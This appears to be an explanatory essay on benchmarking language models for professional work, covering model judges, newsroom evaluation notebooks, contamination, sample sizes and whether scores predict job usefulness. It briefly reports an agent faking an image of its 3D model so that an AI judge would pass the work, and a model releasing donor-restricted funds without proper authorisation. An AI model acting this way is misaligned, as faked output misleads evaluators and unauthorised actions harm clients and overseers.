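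ByteDance tried to reduce bias by basing the judge's grading on experts' work. For *Xpertbench*, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric from an expert's answer. An expert then revised the draft, and at least one other expert in the field reviewed it. The company also gives the judge examples that experts have graded, a method it calls ShotJudge. This should help the judge apply the experts' standards instead of its own preferences. But the examples also reflect the views of whoever graded them, so a judge given examiner B's examples would still mark like B. A designer could give one judge A's examples and another judge B's, and publish both scores.

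Judges can also react to the wording of a criterion more than to the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict a judge's verdicts on HealthBench from the criteria alone, and it did clearly better than chance. This result alone doesn't show that the judge was reacting to wording, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. For instance, most medical answers tell the user to see a doctor, so anyone could guess that a criterion asking for this will usually be met.

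The results of their second test are more worrying. For each of 493 criteria, they had one model write two answers, one that met the criterion and one that broke it. The verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 37.7% of the pairs. When they kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

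The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed answers and criteria, probably with some mistakes. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the judges that leading benchmarks use today. But any designer could run the test on their own judge in an afternoon. An expert writes one good and one bad answer for each of 50 criteria, and the judge grades all 100. If it passes many of the bad answers, the designer needs a different judge, even if the current one agrees well with other judges.

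## Should a profession share one benchmark or build local tests?

A large hospital could easily spare an expert to check a model judge on 50 criteria, but a newspaper with four reporters will probably never do it. The simplest argument for a shared benchmark is that a professional body could do the work once and both could use the result.

Sharing also makes scores comparable. If every newsroom tests models on different documents, an editor can't tell whether a colleague's 90% is better than her own 80%. A developer is also more likely to care about one score that a whole profession reads than about private scores from 300 newsrooms. So far, though, this influence on developers is mostly a hope. OpenAI trained an experimental model for GDPval, but that is its own test, and journalists are a much smaller market than programmers.

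Developers who care about a score also have a reason to game it. CJR cites a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular site for ranking models. The study found that large companies privately tested many versions of a model there and released only the best scores. This practice can raise the published score through luck alone. If ten versions of a model each answer correctly 80% of the time, the best of them will score about 86% on average on a 100-item benchmark.

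A local test can use an organization's own documents and standards. CJR recommends that newsrooms write "fail tests" for the tasks they care about most. Willison's *Political Email Extraction Leaderboard* describes a benchmark that the data journalist Derek Willis built from 1,000 of the political fundraising emails he collects. A model has to find the name of the committee that paid for each email. No general benchmark is likely to include this task, and Willis can draw new items from the 3,000 to 12,000 emails he collects each month.

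Participants in the workshop at Northwestern disagreed about whether to build a shared benchmark or local tests, and the answer probably depends on the profession. All US tax advisers work from the same federal tax code, so most of them could use the same reference answers. But two newspapers can reasonably disagree about whether to name a 17-year-old who has been charged with a crime, and a shared benchmark would have to mark one of them wrong.

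### A cookbook for newsrooms

The Northwestern team chose to help newsrooms write their own tests. *Towards Ecologically Valid LLM Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025), the first version of their paper, reports a case study that tried this approach and collected feedback from journalists. The later version, dated January 2026, presents an evaluation "cookbook" of three notebooks, which are web documents that mix explanations with short blocks of code that readers can run and edit.

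Each notebook reuses the data behind a published investigation. One uses data from MuckRock's project on AI in freedom-of-information offices, another from The Markup's 2020 story about banned goods on Amazon, and the third from a 2019 Washington Post story that found 1,500 reports of unwanted sexual behavior on six apps in Apple's store. All three test whether a model can extract the information that the reporters extracted by hand, but the material ranges from text files to PDFs and images.

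The notebooks all have the same five parts. Suppose a local newspaper wants to adapt one to find out which restaurants health inspectors have closed:

| Part | What it contains | What the newspaper would put there |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation overview | A plain summary of the task, the data and the scoring | "Finding closures in restaurant inspection reports" |
| Data | What each column means, basic statistics, known gaps and code to download the data | 50 reports that a reporter has already read, with her answers |
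| Task details | The context (such as file format and audience), the prompt, the list of models and a rough cost | Scanned PDFs, for reporters' use only, with a prompt asking for the restaurant, the date and whether the inspector closed it |
| Metrics | The values being tested and how answers become scores | Accuracy, with missed closures counted separately from false alarms |
| Model performance | Code that calculates and displays each model's scores | New code for counting the two kinds of error |

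The prompt and the list of models have their own blocks, so someone who can't program can change them without breaking anything else. Replacing the data and metrics is harder. A small newsroom would need a colleague who can write code, or at least check code written by a language model.

Li and colleagues had to guess what a reporter would ask a model, because the original reporters had published descriptions of their methods but no prompts. They could also use only finished stories, whereas journalists at the workshop wanted to test models while still reporting a story. Two of the three stories are at least six years old, so today's models may well have been trained on them.

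### Inside the FOIA notebook

MuckRock extracted the answers to find out which agencies had said they used machine learning or AI, because it planned to send each of them a records request.

AI Apps' *Benchmark LLMs for Newsrooms* (2025) describes the scoring most clearly. It is a website's summary of a talk the Northwestern team gave that August. For each of the 120 reports, a person recorded the year, the agency and the passage about AI. The team gave five models the same prompts through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models from many companies, and also timed each model.

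To score accuracy, the notebook compares the model's answers with the human ones. This is easy for the year and the agency, but two people might copy out slightly different passages, so the notebook finds the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of characters that appears in both passages.

Suppose the volunteer copied "uses machine learning to remove duplicate records" and the model returned "uses machine learning tools to remove duplicate records". The longest shared run is " to remove duplicate records", which has 28 characters including the first space. If the score is the proportion of the volunteer's 49-character passage that this run covers, the model gets 57%. Losing 43% for one extra word seems harsh, but journalists aren't supposed to add words to a quotation. A model could also get 100% by copying out the whole report, so the designer should limit the length of the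 answer.

For one of its three datasets, the cookbook scores uncertainty by checking how the model responded to entries that a person had marked "unsure". This is a clever use of data that most designers would discard. However, a volunteer may be unsure because the document is ambiguous or because she doesn't know what "predictive coding" means, and only the first is a good reason for a model to be unsure too. A model that always answered "unsure" would also get a perfect score on these entries, so the score is only useful alongside accuracy on the rest.

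A newsroom that reuses the FOIA notebook should consider the consequences of each kind of mistake. Suppose the correct answer is yes for 30 of the 120 reports. Model A misses six of them and makes no other mistakes, so it is 95% accurate. Model B finds all 30 but wrongly marks 12 others as yes, so it is 90% accurate. MuckRock would probably prefer model B, because a false yes leads to one unnecessary request, while a false no means that nobody asks the agency for its records.

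Changing the prompt can also make the reference answers wrong. Many agencies said yes because of ordinary document search tools, which a newsroom interested only in chatbots would not count. The newsroom could rewrite the prompt in a minute, but someone would then have to reread the reports and redo the answers.

The team ran its models in the summer of 2025, and developers have released several generations since. A current ranking would require rerunning the notebook, which mostly means editing the list of models.

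### Who can share the data?

The cookbook depends on reporters publishing their data, and they rarely do. Li and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the available datasets included answers that a reporter had checked. The supply is also shrinking. Klein reports in *Open Journalism* that news organizations create over 80% fewer new public code repositories than they did at the peak in 2016, and that the New York Times published none in 2024.

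Newsrooms have plenty of unpublished material, but they told the Northwestern team they would share it only for research, not for a public benchmark. Li and colleagues point out that newsrooms compete for revenue and have little immediate reason to help each other. Professionals in law and medicine often can't share their material. A lawyer, for example, can't publish a client's file without permission, and the client has nothing to gain from giving it.

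Ownership is a separate problem from confidentiality. A newsroom's archive may contain photographs and articles licensed from news agencies, and the newsroom can't share them even if they contain no secrets.

Organizations can lose control of confidential material before they publish anything. *Breaking News* (2024) found journalists in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, who had pasted in confidential correspondence with their sources. A newsroom that tests a commercial model on real tips also sends those tips to another company. It should read the company's terms first, or use an open-weight model on its own computers.

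Expert labeling is the other major cost, and it varies widely with the task. Two reporters who each spend five minutes on each of 50 inspection reports need a little over eight hours in total, while two lawyers who each spend two hours on each of 50 contracts need 200 hours. A law firm that has paid for labels might not want to give them to its competitors, which is a good reason for a bar association to pay for them.

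### Public, private, redacted or invented?

Publishing a benchmark's items lets outsiders look for mistakes. Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* describes its source-annotation benchmark as fully open, including every model's output, so anyone can check whether its reference justifications are reasonable. *BenchBrowser* (2026) argues that people choosing models need to see the items and rubrics, because benchmarks can rank models differently depending on how their designers framed the questions.

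But published items can end up in training data. If a model has memorised a share m of the items and has a true accuracy of a on the rest, its score is:

score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model with a true accuracy of 70% that has memorised a fifth of the items would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, ahead of a model with a true accuracy of 75% that has memorised none.

Designers have four main sources of data, and none is best in every respect:

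| Source | Realism | Openness | Resistance to contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records and published data | High for work on public documents, poor for confidential work | Anyone can check the items | Weak, especially for old material |
| Private test set | Highest | Outsiders see only the scores | Strong while the items stay private |
| Redacted records | High, unless the redactions remove important clues | Possible, but readers may identify people | Weak once published |
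| Invented case files | Depends on who writes them | Anyone can check the items | Strong at first, weak once published |

It is hard to hide people's identities without removing clues that the test depends on. In the story about the housing scheme, the editor learned from a name in the planning file that the "local resident" was selling the land. If the designer blacks out all the names, no model can discover this. Giving each person one false name throughout the documents would keep the clue, but a description such as "the head teacher of the village school" still identifies someone.

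Invented files, like Surge AI's tax records, avoid the privacy problem. But they tend to be tidier than real ones, because writers include the details that matter to the question and forget the irrelevant letters and duplicate receipts. A firm could check them by running the same models on invented files and on a private set of real ones. If the models rank in the same order on both, the profession can use the invented files in public with more confidence.

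For confidential work, it is probably most practical for a university or professional body to hold the real documents, run the models and publish the scores with a few sample items. Outsiders would have to trust the institution, but they would have to trust each newsroom anyway if the tests stayed private.

The people who run a local test can also contaminate it. If an editor keeps rewriting the prompt until the model does well on her 50 reports, she has fitted the prompt to those reports, and it may do worse on the next 50. She should write the prompt using one set of reports and keep the others for a final test.

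### How much can 50 items tell you?

The biggest weakness of local tests is their size. If a model gets a proportion p of n items right, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 50 items and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The model's true accuracy could be anywhere between 69% and 91%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 246 items, nearly five times as many.

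The formula also assumes the items are a random sample of the work. If all 50 inspection reports came from one inspector with neat handwriting, it would make the result look more precise than it is.

Testing two models on the same items helps because we can ignore the items that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose model X gets 40 right and model Y gets 44. Of the eight items where only one model is right, Y gets six. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 29% of the time, so the newspaper shouldn't pay much extra for Y.

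A small test is better at exposing a terrible model than at showing that a model is ready. A model that gets 20 of 50 reports wrong is clearly not ready, even allowing for the margin of error. But a model that makes no serious mistakes on 50 items could still make one about 6% of the time.

### Can newsrooms combine their tests?

If ten newspapers each found that Y beat X on six of the eight items where the models differed, Y would have won 60 out of 80, which would almost never happen by chance. Ten inconclusive tests can therefore give a clear answer together, as long as every newspaper tested both models. If some tested only X and others only Y, the difference might mean that one group had easier documents.

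Each newspaper would also need to know what the others had done. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard form for reporting a model's results. The form lists the languages and types of input tested, and the benchmark, metric and prompting method behind each score. It also has space for safety results and outside risk assessments, and should come with a way for readers to challenge the claims.

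Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The card listed 11 tests of capability but named the metric for only five. Empty boxes on a form make it easier to notice what developers leave out. The cards are for developers, so a newsroom's version would need extra fields. Li and colleagues suggest adapting the idea so that practitioners can record their own tests in a standard way.

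The newspaper could state on its card that one reporter wrote the reference answers, that the documents were scanned reports from 2026, and that only reporters would see the output. It should also include the exact prompt and the model's version. Another editor could then see that the test is relevant to her scanned court records but probably not to summaries for readers. *DICE* (2025), a proposal for judging models in context, would also let her add, remove or reweight the qualities being scored.

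Published benchmark results are often hard to reproduce or compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half of cases. If specialists can't reproduce each other's scores on the same benchmark, newsrooms will find it even harder to compare scores on different ones.

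A small shared core of items would make local tests easier to compare. Exam boards similarly put some of the same questions in different versions of an exam to find out which version was harder. Suppose a model scores 90% on one newsroom's test and 70% on another's. If both newsrooms also ran 30 common items and got nearly the same score on them, the second newsroom probably has harder documents. If the scores on the common items differ too, the newsrooms are probably using different prompts, settings or versions of the model, and should resolve those differences before comparing other scores.

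The shared core has to be public, or at least open to every newsroom, so models will eventually memorise it. Once every newsroom scores close to 100%, the core no longer shows differences in how they run the model, and someone has to write new items. But replacing 30 items is much less work than replacing a whole benchmark, and the newsrooms can keep their own items private.

A small shared core supplemented by local tests seems best for journalism, where standards vary a lot. Tax and medicine could reasonably have a much larger core, because more of their answers are the same everywhere. But a hospital would still need test items on its own forms and referral rules.

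### When the rules change

Reference answers go out of date. If Congress changed the tax rules for selling a home, a model that applied the new law would lose points for a correct answer about Anna's condominium. The correct answer also depends on when she asks, since a warning about August 2027 will make no sense in 2028. The instructions should therefore state the date on which the adviser is answering.

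Practice can change without any new law. A newspaper might stop naming people charged with minor crimes, and its old stories would then be bad reference answers.

Designers can make a benchmark easier to update by recording the rule behind each item and the date someone last checked it. When a rule changes, they can search for the affected items, then fix or retire them. They should give the revised benchmark a new version number and run a few models on both versions, so that people can tell whether a model's score fell because the model got worse or because the test got harder.

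Local tests are easier to update because the editor who changes the policy can speak directly to whoever runs the test. They are also easier to abandon when that person leaves. A shared benchmark can have a paid maintainer, but it can also stay online for years after the funding ends, with no warning that its answers are out of date. Reuel and colleagues include a field that states whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded, but filling it in is voluntary, and someone who has abandoned a benchmark is unlikely to come back to do it. An expiry date on each item would be safer because it would work even if nobody maintained the benchmark.

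## Do benchmark scores predict usefulness at work?

Even if a benchmark has up-to-date rules, realistic files and a careful rubric, an accounting firm may not know whether the top model would save its staff time. To find out, the firm needs predictive evidence, which shows that test scores track an outcome outside the test. That outcome could be the share of the model's work that a manager accepts, the hours saved after subtracting time spent checking, or the number of errors that reach a client. Employers check hiring tests this way by testing applicants, hiring some of them, and seeing a year later whether those with higher scores do better work.

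A test can closely resemble the job and still predict very little about how useful a model will be. Suppose a newspaper tests models on summaries of its own council papers. If the editor has to read the papers anyway before she publishes, a model that scores 95% saves her no more time than one that scores 80%. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) separates whether a test resembles real use from what happens when people use the tool. It proposes following people as they use AI for repeated tasks.

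Scores can also predict which model is best without predicting how good it is. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a benchmark, while managers accept 10%, 15% and 20% of their work. A firm that used the benchmark to pick a model would choose the best one, but would have to redo four-fifths of its work rather than the one-fifth it might expect from the score.

### Twelve accountants against Claude

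Few benchmark developers test people who do the job. Mercor did so for accounting, and *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports the results. Mercor hired 12 licensed junior accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They worked without AI on simplified versions of four tasks from Mercor's benchmark APEX-Accounting. Each task was part of closing a company's books at the end of the month. The accountant had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table.

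The accountants scored about 37% on average, with attempts ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. It cost $0.21 for every criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for an accountant on the median US wage. Mercor wanted to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

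Twelve people are enough to show a gap this large. The small number of tasks is a bigger problem, because Claude's 20 attempts covered only four tasks. A model that could do 80% of such tasks perfectly would still have a 41% chance of completing four randomly chosen tasks perfectly.

The simplification also made a big difference. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Opus 5 at 54.5% on the full benchmark and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 61.8%. The 12 accountants have not attempted the full tasks and would probably score below 37% on them.

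The accountants' low scores are a reason to doubt that the test measures how well they do their jobs. They had licences and years of experience, so most were presumably doing those jobs well enough. Barton explains that the task writers had been trying to stump models, so they added hidden requirements that built on one another. One overlooked number could ruin the whole score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%.

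Mercor could have learned more by asking the participants' employers to rate their work. If the accountants who did well on the test also had better ratings, that would be a little evidence that the test predicts performance at work, although 12 people are too few for a firm answer.

Mercor chose the tasks, the conditions and the scoring, and a story about AI beating accountants is good publicity with its customers. But Barton says clearly that the results don't mean accountants can be replaced, and quotes a task author who thinks the results came from the conditions and the scoring.

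### What does 56% of an accountant's work look like?

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes the full benchmark, which Mercor built with the finance software company Ramp. It has 160 tasks at 10 invented companies, with nearly 14 criteria per task. The main score is the percentage of criteria met. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first with 56.4%.

A firm can't use a reconciliation that scores only 56%, though. In one published example, a model had to check whether a law firm had recorded its clients' costs correctly. Muse Spark 1.1 met 11 of the 24 criteria, but missed the mistake that the task was built around, which was that the firm had recorded $23,500 in contract attorney fees as an expense instead of an asset. The model told the boss in the scenario that the accounts needed no adjustment.

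Benchek and colleagues also ran each model eight times on every task. The best model met all the criteria at least once on 21.5% of tasks, but no model met them all eight times on more than 2.6%. These two figures can be far apart for an inconsistent model. A model with a 50% chance of getting a task right on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time, but will succeed every time only 0.4% of the time. The first figure matters to someone who can easily spot the right answer among eight, while the second is more relevant to an accountant who can't.

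The score also depends on the budget. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% when it could spend $1 on each task and 55.2% when it could spend up to $50. A firm that bought the model for its top score and then capped spending per task would get much worse work than that score suggested.

### One model, four very different scores

Other benchmarks of professional work give quite different impressions of the same model:

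| Benchmark | Time a person would need | What counts as success | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | About 1.8 hours | The answer meets every criterion | 73.5% |
| APEX-Accounting | Not stated | Share of criteria met | 61.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Days or weeks | The output passes every automatic check | 43.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours | Evaluators think a client would accept the work | 21.3% |

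*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests models on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals spent 5 to 10 days acting out a client project, with emails, spreadsheets and slides, and then wrote tasks that a model could do with the resulting files. In January 2026, the best model passed 24.0% of the 480 tasks. Mercor now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, but that score is on a revised version of the benchmark, so some of the increase may come from the revision.

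Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 experts helped build it, many by submitting projects they had already completed. In the first results, published in June in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), models passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. The current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9% on 122 public tasks. The two figures cover different mixes of tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Snorkel AI also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on an older public set.

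*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. The researchers bought most of the projects from the freelancers who had done the work. In October 2025, the best agent matched the freelancer on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newest model.

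*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, lists the top scores in February 2026 as 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. Someone who followed only one of these tests could easily have misjudged how capable models were at the time.

### Why the scores differ

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that the kind of work mattered more than its length within the Remote Labor Index. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Differences in task length roughly fit the table, but the benchmarks also test different kinds of work. Most of the Index consists of visual and audio work, while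 most APEX-Agents tasks require a written answer.

The scoring rule matters at least as much. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 43.4% on Agents' Last Exam, but the same work scores 71.6% with partial credit. The higher score exceeds the model's 61.8% on APEX-Accounting, which also gives partial credit. The number of criteria matters too. Passing all of them is easier on APEX-Agents, where a task has about four criteria, than it would be on APEX-Accounting, where a task has nearly 14.

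The benchmarks also differ in which tasks they accept. Agents' Last Exam admits only tasks with output that software can check or that an expert can reduce to something measurable. Under this rule, Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept reproducing a particular existing game, even though clients rarely pay for an exact copy of something they already have.

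Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics but dropped them because a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. Their evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. This is closer to a real outcome than a list of criteria, but the client is imaginary. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but they rejected at least 97% of each agent's work, so they would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance.

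Replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge produced much higher scores. The Center for AI Safety adjusted a judge until it matched people's verdicts on older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and the judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice.

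The rise from 2.5% also overstates how much the models improved. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety later gave agents up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized the work until it passed review. This is encouraging for buyers, because a better set-up can make the same model more useful.

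### Code that passes the tests

Programming offers better evidence about whether work that passes a test gets used, because projects record which changes they accept. SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench items, counts a fix as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads the code and decides whether to add it to the project, or "merge" it.

The evaluation group METR compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

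Even after this generous adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard. Some of the rejected code was just untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. GPT-5's code was much less tidy than the Claude models' code, which a buyer couldn't have learned from the test results.

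METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. The study improved on an earlier one, in which METR's own staff reviewed AI code for 18 much harder tasks.

Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often wrote the tests to check one particular fix, after a long discussion that the model never sees. A different fix may be just as good and still fail. METR looked for this problem in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 issues.

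Work that a maintainer accepts may still not save time. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Those models are now very old, but the trial is one of the few cases where researchers can compare a benchmark score with a measured effect on work, and the score was misleading.

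### Much more code, a few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured effects on a much larger scale, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their activity changed. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

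More new apps have appeared in several of the big app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown, so the extra releases don't seem to have found many users.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two carried equal weight at one stage of the work, the formula would be:

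output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays fixed at 1, increasing the amount of code from 1 to 2.8 raises output by only 24%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by 26%. A model could therefore become far better at writing code, and score far higher on a coding benchmark, without much changing what the team delivers.

The study is observational, so developers who adopted AI may have differed from the others in ways that the matching missed. It mostly covers public code, and companies may work differently. It also didn't compare individual models' benchmark scores with their effects. But the effects grew with each generation of tools and roughly followed the release of major models. Better models seem to have been more useful, though by much less than the amount of extra code suggests.

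### What a single task leaves out

Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time. Core activities, such as analysis and drafting, took up 47% of it. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration and other tasks. If a model halved the time spent on all core activities, it would save less than a quarter of the working week, even if nobody had to check the results.

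Like GDPval, these benchmarks leave out conversations with clients and colleagues. Benchek and colleagues dropped every task that needed a person's input, though they acknowledge that real accountants constantly have to decide whether to ask or to make an assumption. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to people. It makes sense to exclude such work from a test that has to be the same each time, but freelancers need to talk to clients to get and keep work.

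Work also passes between colleagues. If a consultant changes a sales forecast, someone has to correct the slides, budget and client letter that relied on the old one. *DeliverBench* (2026) is one of several newer benchmarks that test models on multi-stage projects, where later work depends on earlier results.

Checking a model's output also takes time, as it did on GDPval, and someone other than the model's user may have to do it. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects now receive more low-quality AI code, which takes up their main developers' time. A survey of only the people who submit the code would miss that time and might suggest that AI had made everyone faster.

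Someone also has to be responsible for the result. In one APEX-Accounting task, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The model loses some points for this on the benchmark, but at a real charity, an accountant who had approved the release would have to explain it to the donor. The accountant would probably also check everything the model did for months afterwards, which could cancel the time saved on many good answers.

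Benchmarks rarely measure how a model affects the clients of the professionals who use it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that helps doctors take notes. Patients never use it, but its mistakes end up in their records. A hospital that measured only the doctors' time could call the tool a success while it was harming patients. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that benchmarks alone can't reveal such second-order effects.

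### How training for a test weakens it

Sun and colleagues welcome the use of benchmarks as engineering targets, because a good target can speed up progress on useful work. Vidgen and colleagues note that partial scores are especially helpful for training, because they reward a model for getting closer to the right answer.

But training can make a benchmark score a worse predictor of performance on the job. Suppose that careful models do well both at closing a company's books and at dealing with its suppliers. A benchmark that tests only closing the books will then predict performance on both. Now suppose a developer buys 5,000 practice tasks on closing the books, none of them from the benchmark, and trains its model on them. The model gets better at closing the books, and its score jumps. But it may be no better with suppliers, in which case the benchmark now overstates how useful the model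 is for the whole job.

Mercor has added new tasks written by its experts to some public benchmarks, including BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information online:

| | Original BrowseComp | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% |

Mercor's questions may be harder, which would lower every score but wouldn't explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from last of these three to first. Some of the change could be luck, and some could be because the other models had learned more about the original test than about searching. Mercor sells new tasks, so it has an interest in showing that old ones are no longer useful.

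Sun and colleagues released only about a tenth of their tasks, but keeping the rest private doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found in a simulation that private test sets don't always narrow the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction.

Designers can also weaken the link between scores and usefulness by favoring tasks that models find hard. Mercor picked the companies for APEX-Accounting partly because three leading models had done badly on the companies' tasks. If a model can do 900 of 1,000 ordinary tasks, and the designer keeps the 100 it fails and 50 of those it can do, it will score 33% on the benchmark, although it can do 90% of the original tasks.

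### The case for using benchmarks anyway

A benchmark can test 15 models in a few days and be rerun when new versions come out. A field trial takes months and may finish after the developer has replaced the model. Despite its results, METR doesn't tell people to stop comparing models by their scores. Brand and Burnham expect models that score higher on the three benchmarks they reviewed to be more useful in practice, mainly when assisting with separate tasks. This is an informed guess rather than a measurement, but it seems likely.

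The model judge that tripled GPT-5.5's score on the Remote Labor Index still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order). A firm could use a cheap judge like this to make a shortlist, then pay people to examine the top two or three models.

Benchmarks are probably most useful for ruling models out, but a firm has to choose the cutoff carefully. Mercor's accountants averaged less than 50% on the simplified tasks, so a 50% cutoff would have rejected the average accountant. A low score is a good reason to reject a model only if people who do the job well would pass, so the designer should test some of them first. Without human scores, a firm can still reject a model that does much worse than its rivals at the same price.

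### A field study that would test prediction

A direct test of whether benchmark scores predict usefulness could use bookkeepers, because they do similar work for many clients every month. Suppose 60 bookkeepers each choose seven small clients. A computer randomly assigns each client to one of six models or to no AI for three months. All the models use the same screen and spending limit, so the bookkeepers don't know which one they are using. A supervisor, who also doesn't know which model was used, reviews the accounts before they go to the client.

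The researchers would record each model's benchmark scores before the study began. They would then measure:

- the total time for each set of accounts, including the time spent on checking and corrections
- whether the supervisor accepted the accounts without changes
- errors that anyone found in the following six months
- complaints and questions from the client

Each model would handle 180 sets of accounts. If supervisors accepted about 70%, the margin of error would be around 7 percentage points, or somewhat more because the same clients come back each month. Three months would also give the bookkeepers time to learn where a model goes wrong, which a one-day experiment would not.

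The number of models is the weak point, because with only six, the correlation between benchmark scores and acceptance would have to be above 0.81 before the researchers could rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Using 12 models would lower that threshold to 0.58, but each model would then handle fewer accounts. The six should also range from mediocre to excellent, because even a good benchmark can't predict much about models that are nearly identical.

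The researchers should compare the benchmark with simpler predictors, such as the model's release date and price. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so almost any test would correlate somewhat with usefulness. If the release date predicted the supervisors' decisions just as well, the firm could use it instead of leaderboards.

Where random assignment isn't possible, researchers could match firms that adopt a model with similar firms that don't, as Demirer and colleagues did with programmers. The models in either study would be out of date by the time it was finished. The firms could extend the study by replacing the oldest model every few months, which would also show whether the benchmark still predicted usefulness at work once developers had started training for it.
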